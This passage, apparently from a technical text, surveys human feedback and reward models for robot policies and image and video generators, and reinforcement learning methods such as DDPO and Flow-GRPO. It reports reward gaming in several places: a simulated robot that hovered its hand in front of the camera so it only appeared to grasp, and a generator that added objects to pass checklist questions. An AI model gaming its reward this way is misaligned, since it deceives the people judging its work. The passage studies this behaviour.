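Christiano and colleagues used clip comparison for Atari games and simulated robots. The method suits qualities visible in a very short clip, and it needs little feedback, since people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the system saved effort by asking people to compare the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. In a longer task, however, the two clips may come from different stages. If one shows a robot reaching for a plate and the other shows it putting down a cup, there may be no sensible way to choose between them.

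Grading a whole attempt, either as success or failure or on a scale, measures it against an absolute standard. A comparison has a winner even when both attempts failed, and the Bradley-Terry scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so they cannot show whether either attempt was good enough. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 robot reward models by the question each is used to answer, and separates "is the task done?" from "which is better?". A robot that has to decide when to stop needs an answer to the first question. But a grade for a whole attempt does not show which actions caused the result (the credit assignment problem), and if nearly every attempt fails, nearly every grade is the same.

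In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), raters watch two complete attempts at a task, name the criteria that matter in their own words, such as speed or care with fragile objects, and pick a winner on each. This handles the common case in which one attempt is faster and the other is safer, where an overall preference would depend on what the rater happened to value. The reward model takes the wording of the criterion as an input, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same.

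Across four tasks on a real robot and two in simulation, the method did better than success-or-failure rewards and single-preference methods by 38 percentage points. The method also gives the policy a separate score for each criterion, so the gain can't be attributed to the question alone. The researchers report that their policies could combine behaviours in ways the data did not contain, which would be difficult with a single score. In one simulated task, the starting data showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg quickly and on the right peg slowly, and the goal was to place it on the right peg quickly.

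When a person takes over the controls, their actions are recorded as a correction, which shows what the agent should have done in the situation it had reached. The other methods can't provide this because raters judge only what the agent did. If neither of two attempts includes a good grasp, for example, comparing them won't show the agent how to make one. However, corrections require someone who can operate the robot to be present while it runs, whereas raters can give the other kinds of feedback from recordings, even weeks later. Corrections also don't rank the actions that the person did not interrupt.

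### Judging from a partial view

Feedback from recordings depends on what the camera captured. In the 2017 experiments, OpenAI found that a simulated robot meant to grasp objects had learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Because a camera flattens three dimensions into two, a robot hand hovering in front of an object can look almost the same as one grasping it. The person comparing clips reasonably preferred those in which the robot seemed to hold the object. The reward model learned to score such images highly, and reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever behaviour produced them, including moving the hand between the camera and the object, which is easier than grasping it.

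The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. Hiring more raters would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same illusion and probably agreed about it. High agreement shows that people read the evidence in the same way, but the evidence may still be insufficient. WebGPT's contractors also had a partial view, since they saw only the quotes that the model had selected.

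A tie option doesn't solve this problem either, because a tie means that two attempts look equally good, not that the rater can't tell which is better. The benchmark in Liang and colleagues' survey of robot reward models does label whether each camera view is enough to judge the task. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed from up to three cameras. None of the 27 automatic evaluators tested in the survey indicated when the decisive view was missing.

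### How many judgments fit into an hour

The time per judgment limits how much feedback a project can afford. Suppose that a rater needs 10 seconds to look at a pair and answer one question, plus the time to play both recordings once at normal speed. For recordings of $d$ seconds, the number of judgments per hour is

$$n = \frac{3600}{2d + 10}$$

| What the rater compares | Time per pair | Judgments per hour | Hours for 10,000 judgments |
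|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | 10 seconds | 360 | 28 |
| Two ten-second videos | 30 seconds | 120 | 83 |
| Two five-minute episodes | 10 minutes 10 seconds | 5.9 | 1,694 |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out breaks, second viewings and quality checks. Playing the episodes at four times normal speed would raise the last rate to about 22 an hour, but it would make jerky or careless movement harder to notice.

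In real projects, rating speed depends as much on what raters are asked to do as on the medium. In OpenAI's backflip experiment, the rater compared clips more than twice as fast as the example assumes for still images. For RichHF-18K, raters spent about 3,000 hours marking up roughly 18,000 images in detail, with three annotations per image. That is about 18 annotations an hour, or more than three minutes each.

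The same arithmetic shows why it helps to ask several questions about long recordings. At 10 seconds per answer, five questions about a pair of images take five times as long as one. Five questions about a pair of five-minute episodes take 10 minutes 50 seconds instead of 10 minutes 10 seconds, because the rater spends nearly all of that time watching. The rater can therefore give about 28 answers an hour instead of about 6. This is a practical reason to use Torne and colleagues' approach, although five answers about one pair are less varied evidence than single answers about five pairs.

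### When raters want different things

People sometimes disagree because they are careless or don't know what the user had in mind, but two careful, well-informed people can also prefer different pictures. Wu and colleagues allowed for this when hiring labellers by setting no fixed standard for passing the entry test. Candidates whose choices differed from the checkers' could still get the job if they explained their reasons well.

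Most datasets combine annotators' answers, which hides differences of taste. Liang and colleagues averaged the three scores for each RichHF-18K image. If two people give a picture 5 and 1, its average is 3, the same as for a picture that both found mediocre, even though the first picture would delight one of them. Ma and colleagues went further and trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. Their filter removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ.

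Training can then make a model produce the majority's preferred style for almost everyone, even when the majority is small. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer painterly pictures and 40% prefer photographic ones. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Under the KL-penalised objective, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a painterly picture by $\exp(0.41/\beta)$. With the $\beta$ of 0.02 that both OpenAI teams used for text, that factor is several hundred million. Real training stops far short of the ideal policy, and image models use other settings, but training still pushes the model towards painterly pictures, and the 40% would rarely get the style they wanted.

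One remedy is to keep the criteria separate and let users weigh them. Liu and colleagues let users set weights for visual quality, motion and text alignment when they generate a video. If one clip scores 2 for visual quality and 0 for motion, and another scores 0 and 1.5, the first ranks higher with equal weights, but the second ranks higher if motion counts double. Users of the robot policies of Torne and colleagues can similarly ask for a high score on care or on speed without retraining. Both methods require users to know what they want, and users can adjust only the criteria that raters judged.

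The alternative is to infer a person's taste from past choices. Pick-a-Pic makes this possible because it stores an anonymous identifier with each judgment. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to fit a separate reward for each of 631 users, and tests each reward on 50 held-out comparisons from the same user. This is a stricter test than agreement with an average rater, since the reward has to predict one particular person's choices. But the 631 were the users with the most recorded comparisons, and the method would have far less data for a new user who has made only five choices.

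## Reward models for images and video

InstructGPT's reward model took the prompt and response as one string of tokens, so a language model with a new last layer could score them. A reward model for images has to relate words to pixels. The first ones were built on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that could already do this. Many later ones use much larger models that can also answer questions about an image.

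### From similarity to preference

CLIP consists of two networks, called encoders, one of which turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other images. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The inner product of the two vectors measures how well a text fits a picture. It is a poor measure of the picture's quality, since a blurred photograph of a dog can still fit the caption "a photograph of a dog". On the Pick-a-Pic test set, CLIP similarity scored 60.8% at predicting users' choices, compared with 56.8% for random guessing.

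Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons. The score for a prompt $x$ and an image $y$ is

$$s(x, y) = T \; E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

where $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ are the encoders and $T$ is a learned scale. Suppose that $T$ is 100 and that two pictures have inner products of 0.31 and 0.30 with the prompt. Their scores are 31 and 30, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the one-point difference into a 73% chance that the user picks the first picture. Training adjusts both encoders to make such predictions fit the users' choices, much as InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings. If the user declared a tie, the target is 50%, which pulls the two scores together. The team also gave less weight to each comparison from a frequently repeated prompt. The whole run took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

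PickScore was good enough for best-of-n sampling. When it chose among pictures made from different noise and slightly different wordings of the prompt, raters preferred its choice to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. However, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it sometimes scored a more attractive picture higher than one that followed the prompt.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in a similar way on their HPDv2 comparisons to produce HPS v2. This raised accuracy on HPDv2 from 65.1% to 83.3%.

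Both models inherit a weakness from CLIP. They encode the image and the text separately and compare them only through the inner product of two vectors. "A red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball" mention the same objects and colours, so their vectors may be too similar to distinguish the right picture from the wrong one. ImageReward, from Xu and colleagues, starts from BLIP, a different image-text model, and combines the text and image features before a small network scores them. It is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs taken from the annotators' rankings.

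### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. It converts an image into vectors and processes them together with the tokens of the prompt, so it can relate individual words to parts of the image. For a video, the input is a series of frames.

The simplest way to get a score from a VLM is to add a scoring layer, as InstructGPT's developers did with a language model. HPSv3, from Ma and colleagues, works this way. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a larger scorer, built on a VLM with 27 billion parameters. They add a marker token to the end of the input, and a single linear layer converts the VLM's internal state at that token into a Bradley-Terry score. They trained the scorer on about five million votes from Arena, a public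 website where people compare pictures from two models without knowing which model made which.

According to *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), VisionReward uses a vision-language model (VLM) to answer yes-or-no questions about details of a picture, and the score is a weighted sum of the answer probabilities. The individual answers show where a picture lost points. UnifiedReward and RewardDance instead use VLMs fine-tuned on human-labelled data to generate the evaluation directly through next-token prediction.

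VideoReward gives video clips separate scores for appearance, motion and prompt match. The team behind it also collected separate judgments on these three dimensions, and its test set, VideoGen-RewardBench, covers them too. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes VideoGen-RewardBench as a suitable test for video reward models.

A VLM that generates text can also reason before it gives a verdict. Reasoning lets it check one requirement at a time and leaves an explanation that a person can inspect, but it takes longer, and the explanation may mention things that aren't in the picture. A written score doesn't always make a useful reward. Liu, He and colleagues trained an image generator, Z-Image, on scores written by the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B. The trained generator won 28.0% of comparisons with the original and lost 31.3%, with the rest tied. The VLM had often given the same score to every picture made from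 a prompt, so training had no higher-scoring pictures to reinforce.

Reasoning helps more when the model can gather evidence. In *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built SpatialCritic, which first splits a prompt into separate claims. For "a palm tree is closer to the camera than a blue beach umbrella", the claims are that both objects are present, that the umbrella is blue and that the tree is nearer. If SpatialCritic is uncertain about a claim, it uses specialised vision models, such as one that estimates depth, and combines their measurements into a verdict. The team trained it on pairs of images in which one image broke a known requirement, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising overlong reasoning.

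### A reward model made from a generator

Most image reward models come from a different family of networks than the generators they score. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, tried using a generator itself, on the grounds that a network has to represent composition, realism and the match to the prompt in order to produce a good picture. They started with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator built on a diffusion transformer (DiT), and worked as follows:

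1. An encoder compresses the finished picture into a latent, the compact form in which the generator works.
2. The method mixes in 0.5% noise, because the generator was built to process noisy latents. More noise would damage the picture under evaluation.
3. The transformer processes the latent together with the prompt, and the method records its internal values at four of its 38 layers.
4. It averages the values over the whole picture at each layer, joins the four averages and passes them to a small network that outputs the score.

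Yang and colleagues trained the resulting reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data mixture as HPSv3. It reached 77.6% accuracy on HPDv3, just above HPSv3's 76.9%. Training only the small scoring network gave 72.3%, so much of the information was already in the generator. The middle and later layers were the most useful. A predictor using a single layer reached 58.7% with the first layer and 72.0% with layer 24, but the last few layers gave lower accuracy than layer 24.

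This design also saves computation when the reward model and the generator use the same latents, because the reward model can score them without decoding them into pixels and encoding them again. Scoring took 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. When the team used each model to train a generator, automatic judges scored the one trained with DiT-Reward higher for realism and detail but slightly lower for following the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model contributes better knowledge of visual structure, while a VLM remains better at understanding instructions.

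### Checklists built from the prompt

A preference score gives one verdict on everything at once, so an attractive picture can score well despite a missing object. A rubric reward instead turns the prompt into a list of questions that a VLM can answer about the picture. Ban and colleagues combined the two, using three signals with equal weight:

- The preference score came from their Arena reward model.
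- The faithfulness checklist covered what the prompt asked for. A language model wrote about 18 questions per prompt in advance, and the reward was the share to which the VLM answered yes. Some questions depended on others. For a colouring page with tiny skulls, "Are the skulls tiny?" failed automatically if there were no skulls.
- The constraint checklist covered what should be absent, such as scenery behind a logo that was meant to have no background. It applied only to prompts that a language model had classed as strict, about 31% of the total. "Cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so adding a garden to it would cost nothing.

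The team rescaled each signal to the same average and spread before adding them, so that none would dominate just because its numbers were larger. They then used reinforcement learning to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, on the total. The table shows how often two automatic judges preferred each trained version to the original. Each pair was judged in both orders of presentation, and a split result counted as half a win.

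| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| All three signals | 64.2% | 56.1% |

Training on the preference score alone made the generator add generic decoration and omit things the prompt had asked for. Training on the faithfulness checklist alone made it produce less detail. When trained on both, it sometimes added objects that made it easier to answer yes to the checklist questions. One prompt asked for toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint checklist penalises additions like this, but when the team applied it to every prompt, the generator also left out harmless background detail, and the win rate under Gemini fell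 from 64.2% to 60.5%.

The evidence for combining preference and faithfulness is fairly strong, because both judges rated the pair well above either signal alone. The evidence for the constraint checklist is weaker. The checklist made almost no difference under GPT-5.4, although it helped under both judges when PickScore replaced the Arena reward model. Each result comes from a single training run, and the team reported the best of five checkpoints according to Gemini. People did not check the faithfulness questions.

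Votes from Arena users provide a check that doesn't depend on automatic judges. Ban and colleagues raised FLUX.2-dev's Arena rating from 1,133 to 1,202 after adding safeguards against two faults the generator had developed and averaging the weights of two trained versions. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point advantage means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. A second generator, Ideogram 4, gained about 20 points, which is close to the margin of error. The votes show that the method as a whole worked on FLUX.2-dev, but not how much each signal contributed.

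Training with checklists still needs human votes. When the team repeated the training with preference models that had learned from fewer votes, the win rate under Gemini fell from 64.2% with the full set of about 5.6 million to 61.1% with 500,000, 60.7% with 100,000 and 53.7% with about 10,000. Most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 votes, which a well-funded research group could collect.

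### Can a reward do without annotation?

PromptEcho, the method that Liu, He and colleagues proposed in April 2026, uses no preference data and trains no reward model. It shows a picture to an unmodified VLM along with a request to describe it, then measures how probable the original prompt would be as the description. For a prompt $x$ with $n$ tokens, an image $y$ and a fixed request $q$, the reward is

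$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, y,\, q)$$

where $p$ is the probability the VLM gives to each token after the ones before it. Suppose a six-token prompt mentions a red cube. If the VLM gives "red" a probability of 0.6 when the cube is red and 0.05 when it is blue, and the other tokens are equally likely in both cases, the correct picture scores 0.41 higher. Some tokens are easy to predict from grammar alone, but this affects every picture made from the same prompt in much the same way, so it largely cancels out when training compares them.

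The same VLM gave uninformative written scores, but used this way it produces a finely graded number, with no randomness from generating text. Z-Image trained with PromptEcho won 61.5% of comparisons with the original and lost 34.7%. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours, counts and positions, rose from 0.75 to 0.82. A smaller VLM with 8 billion parameters also worked, though less well. All these results come from automatic evaluation, and the comparisons with the original used prompts of the same kind as the training data.

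PromptEcho uses hardly any human feedback, if feedback means people's judgments of a model's outputs. People still influence it indirectly, since they made much of the text and many of the images that VLMs learn from, and the researchers chose about 100,000 high-quality images for the VLM to caption, which supplied the training prompts. But these sources mostly convey how people describe pictures, not which ones they like. A beautiful picture and an ugly one can fit a description equally well. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not help with fine points of photographic aesthetics. PromptEcho can replace some of the human work of checking whether a picture follows the prompt, but not preference data where taste matters.

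### How accurately the models predict people's choices

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of images that people have compared, counting how often it scores the preferred image higher. Yang and colleagues compiled results for four test sets. The last row gives the rates of agreement between people that the datasets' creators reported.

| Reward model | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
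|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| *Agreement between people* | *76.5%* | *about 62–93%* | *68.0%* | *65.3%* |

On three of the four sets, the best models slightly exceed human agreement, which can happen even if they judge pictures no better than people do. Suppose each annotator independently gives the more popular answer 78% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on about 66% of pairs, but a model that always gives the popular answer will match either of them on 78%. Agreement between two people is therefore a rough guide to the highest score a model can reach, not a strict limit. PickScore probably benefits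 from this, since it has no more information about what a particular user had in mind than the outside raters who scored 68.0%.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* shows a much larger gap. For this test, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected pictures from newer generators and had three professional annotators compare each pair. On the 1,000 text-to-image pairs they kept, the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time. ImageReward's accuracy was 54.0%, barely above chance. GPT-4o, a common judge in earlier research, reached 60.3%, GPT-5 reached 70.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, reached 74.4%. Stronger judges have appeared since, so the current gap may be smaller.

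Part of the gap comes from how the team selected the pairs. They first removed pairs on which almost all of nine automatic judges agreed, which makes the test harder for models. They later removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which raises agreement between people. Even so, people clearly prefer one picture in each remaining pair, and the models miss at least a quarter of these pairs. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) shows that no judge exceeded 66% on prompts from WISE, which tests world knowledge.

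The accuracy figures may also overstate how well judges will perform in training. Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12 percentage points less often when both outputs came from the same model, and reinforcement learning mostly compares such outputs. The benchmark still measures something useful, because judges that did better on it also tended to pick better outputs in best-of-n sampling.

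SpatialCritic has a much higher score on a newer but narrower test. In October 2026, Tan and colleagues reported that it was 95.1% accurate on SpaRW-Eval, which covers spatial relations. It has 8 billion parameters and did better than a general model with 320 billion. But spatial questions, such as whether a palm tree is nearer than an umbrella, have correct answers, so careful people should agree almost every time and the highest achievable accuracy should be close to 100%. The result is good evidence for using measuring tools to check facts, but it provides little evidence about how well reward models predict taste.

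### Measured biases

A judge can be fairly accurate and still respond to cues unrelated to quality. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested this with 1,196 model-edited images. They compared the verdicts of five VLM judges with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a watermark, a brighter image or a claim about what other evaluators thought. They also repeated some questions unchanged to measure the random variation in each judge's verdicts.

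Swapping the order of the two candidates reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's choices, whereas repeating the same question reversed 1.0% to 10.5%. An invented majority opinion raised ratings from all five judges. Kimi K2.5's ratings changed by an average of about half a point on a ten-point scale, roughly twice their normal variation.

Stickers and boxes drawn on a picture changed ratings more than adjustments to the whole image did. For example, adding a small irrelevant sticker changed Qwen3.5's ratings for preserving detail by an average of 1.6 points. This evidence of bias is less clear than the evidence on order. Huang and colleagues checked that each cue left the requested edit intact, but a judge could reasonably count an unexpected sticker as a failure to preserve the rest of the picture.

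Reward models that score one picture at a time can't have an order bias. Hu et al. and Ban et al. use judges that compare two pictures, so they run every comparison in both orders. This prevents the order from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't recover the correct answer when the verdict changes with the order. Other biases come from the reward model's training or architecture. HPSv3, for example, tends to favour strong colours and contrast, which becomes a serious problem when a generator trains against it for too long.

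### Differences from scoring text

A text reward model receives every character of the response exactly, but an image reward model first has to recognise what is in the picture, and it can fail at this. If it misses a sixth finger, it will score the hand as normal. More preference labels may teach it to detect such faults, but for depth or position, adding a tool that measures them, as Tan and colleagues did, may be more effective.

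Image reward models also tend to be less closely related to the policy than text reward models are. InstructGPT's reward model and policy came from the same family of pretrained language models, so they started with much of the same knowledge. Image generators are usually trained against a separate CLIP-based model or VLM, which doesn't improve when the generator does. An older scorer can therefore fall behind, as ImageReward's 54.0% on recent pictures shows. DiT-Reward is closer to the arrangement used for text.

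Pictures can also change in ways too small for people to care about, such as every pixel becoming 2% brighter. Text has no real equivalent, because replacing even one word is a distinct change. A reward model may still respond to brightness or fine noise, and training could then exploit this sensitivity. To teach their reward model to ignore such differences, Ban and colleagues slightly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of their training pictures at random and added faint noise, but kept people's votes the same.

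## Reinforcement learning for diffusion and flow models

A reward model is enough for best-of-n sampling, but improving the generator itself requires using scores to update its parameters. PPO did this for InstructGPT by adjusting the exact probabilities that a language model gives its own text. Most image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, and calculating such a probability for a finished picture takes a lot of computation, so developers needed something else to adjust.

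### How the generators work

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to pure static, and have a network estimate that noise, given the caption. To generate a new picture, the model starts from static and uses the network to remove some of the noise at each step, often for 40 or 50 steps. Ma, Wei and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) that many generators work on latents instead of pixels to save computation.

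Flow models, which include Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use a simpler mixing rule. For a picture $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$, the mixture at time $t$ is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

so $t = 0$ is the clean picture and $t = 1$ is pure noise. The network learns to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction from picture to noise. Suppose that one number in the picture is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −1.2. Moving back along the velocity gives $0.5 - 0.25 \times (-1.2) = 0.8$, the original value.

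A very noisy picture could have come from many originals, and the network can only predict the average direction toward them. That prediction isn't accurate enough to reach a clean picture in one step, so the sampler (the procedure that generates a picture) takes a short step, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats.

These repeated steps are the reason the probability is hard to calculate. Unlike a text, which has a single sequence of tokens, a picture can arise by infinitely many paths, and its probability adds up all of them:

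$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_T$ is the starting noise and $t$ counts the steps down to zero. Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for a large generator.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

In May 2023, two teams worked around the problem in the same way. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) added a KL penalty to the shared approach.

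Both methods treat the generator as an agent and each denoising step as an action. The agent observes the prompt and the current noisy picture, then produces a slightly cleaner picture. It receives a reward only at the last step, when the reward model scores the finished picture.

Each action has a simple probability, even though the finished picture does not. At every step, a standard diffusion sampler computes a mean and adds a little fresh random noise to it, so the next picture follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve):

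$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\; \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The network supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler's settings fix the standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The policy gradient then becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

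This is the formula used for language models, with a path in place of a text. The reward depends only on the picture at the end of the path, so the average reward over paths equals the average over pictures. The method therefore raises this average without needing the probability of a picture.

To reuse each batch for several updates, both teams also compare the probability of a step under the new parameters with its probability under the old ones, as PPO does for tokens. Take a single number in the picture. The old mean is 0, the new mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the sampler drew 0.3. The ratio is

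$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(0.3)}{p_{\text{old}}(0.3)} = \exp\left(\frac{(0.3 - 0)^2 - (0.3 - 0.1)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right) = e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$$

The update moved the mean towards the sampled value, making that value about 10.5% more likely. Training moves the mean in this direction if the finished picture scored well, and in the opposite direction if it scored badly.

PPO for text usually limits the change in this ratio to about 20%, but Black and colleagues needed a limit of 0.01%. In the one-number example, the mean would reach that limit after moving by about 0.00008.

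### What DDPO and DPOK achieved

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, which took 50 denoising steps per picture. Two of their rewards measured only the picture's compressed file size, one favouring small files and the other large ones. These rewards were a good test of the optimiser, because captions rarely mention file size and no prompt can ask for it. A third reward was an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the fourth, a vision-language model described the picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

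DDPO raised the first three rewards more than a simpler method that weights ordinary diffusion training by reward, even when that method ran for many rounds. For the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 on a scale of 1 to 10 after 20,000 scored pictures. Generating and learning from 50,000 pictures took about four hours on a v4-64 TPU pod, a cluster of Google's AI processors.

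Before training with the fourth reward, Stable Diffusion never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce, but training on many animals and activities together improved the results for it. The model's starting ability on each prompt therefore matters less when the prompts have something in common. The effects also carried over to animals and activities outside the training set, such as a duck taking an exam. Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although the reward did not directly specify that style.

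Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward scores. Their KL penalty had the same problem as the reward, because the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of finished pictures depends on the same integral. They proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is always at least as large, and penalised that sum instead. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence at one step is $(\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2 / 2\sigma^2$, or 0.02 in the worked example.

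Their main experiment trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "a green colored rabbit", using 20,000 generated pictures. They compared each one with a model trained by reward-weighted fine-tuning on the same number of pictures from the original generator. Eight raters preferred the pictures from the reinforcement learning models, both for how well they matched the prompt and for image quality. The original generator often responded to "four roses" with pictures related to a whiskey of that name, and training corrected this.

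They also trained on larger sets of prompts, using 50,000 generated pictures. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a test set for image generators. An aesthetic score barely changed, which suggests that matching the prompts better did not make the pictures look worse. But ImageReward was also the training reward, and people judged only the models trained on single prompts.

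The teams disagreed about whether to use a KL penalty. Fan and colleagues got oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without it. Black and colleagues left it out, citing evidence that it may do no more than stopping training early, and their method scored higher than DPOK's published results on the same four prompts. However, on one of those prompts they saw the aesthetic score fall within 25,000 pictures, an early sign of over-optimisation. The two teams also used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the penalty is needed.

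### Why flow models needed added noise

DDPO relies on the random noise that a diffusion sampler adds at each step. A flow sampler normally uses random noise only as its starting point. The velocity then determines every step, so a given start always leads to the same picture. Without a bell curve of possible next steps, the probability ratio is undefined. Different starts still produce different pictures, but the choice of start doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so training can't make a good start more likely.

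*Flow-GRPO* (2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025), which appeared in the same month, solve this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one during training. Adding noise alone would leave the picture too noisy at every later step, so the new sampler also removes slightly more of the old noise. Its rule for a small change in time $dt$ is

$$dx_t = \left[ v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big) \right] dt + \sigma_t\, dw$$

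Substituting the mixing rule shows that the term $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the original noise $\epsilon$. Because generation runs backwards from $t = 1$, each step subtracts a small multiple of this estimate. The last term, $\sigma_t\, dw$, adds fresh noise. Over a short step of length $\Delta t$, the subtraction lowers the variance (the spread of the values) by $\sigma_t^2 \Delta t$, and the fresh noise raises it by the same amount.

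The two changes also cancel in a stronger sense, because at each moment the random sampler's pictures follow the same distribution as the deterministic sampler's, though any individual picture takes a different path. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) traces the construction to the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under drift and random noise. The match is exact only for a perfect network and infinitely small steps, so it is approximate in real training. Each step is now Gaussian, so the DDPO calculation applies again.

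Both methods also replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers first used for language models. GRPO needs no value function. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and each picture's reward becomes an advantage relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of picture $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a weakness of this formula. Rewards of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 give the same advantages, even though gaps that small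 may be only noise in the reward model.

Every step of a path also receives the same advantage, so if a picture is well composed but has a badly finished hand, the advantage doesn't show which step went wrong. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists this credit assignment problem among the main difficulties of applying GRPO to pictures.

To save computation, *Flow-GRPO* generates its training pictures in only 10 steps. They look worse than normal output, but the differences between them are still useful for training. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the method raised accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95% and accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. Both tests have right answers, so these large gains are evidence more about the optimiser than about people's preferences.

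*DanceGRPO* applies one framework to diffusion and flow models for both images and video. It reports improvements of up to 181% over its baselines on benchmarks that include HPS v2.1, a learned preference score. That figure is the largest of many results, and percentage improvements are hard to interpret for a learned score with an arbitrary zero. Sun and colleagues used *DanceGRPO* as a baseline for their own method on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Dev. The model's GenEval score fell to 0.54 with *DanceGRPO* and reached 0.67 with their method. They attribute the fall to exploitation of the reward model.

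Later work mostly tries to add less noise. One approach uses the random sampler only for a short window of early steps, trains on those steps and leaves the rest deterministic. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the random sampler and bases its update on distances between samples.

### DiffusionNFT: learning without step probabilities

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) needs neither step probabilities nor a random sampler. Its starting point is that pretraining never needed them either. Developers mixed a picture with noise and trained the network to predict the velocity, and DiffusionNFT does the same with pictures that the generator has made itself:

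1. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, using any sampler.
2. The reward model scores the finished pictures, and the method converts each advantage into a weight $r$ between 0 and 1. With advantages capped at 2, an advantage of 1.2 gives a weight of 0.8 and an advantage of zero gives 0.5.
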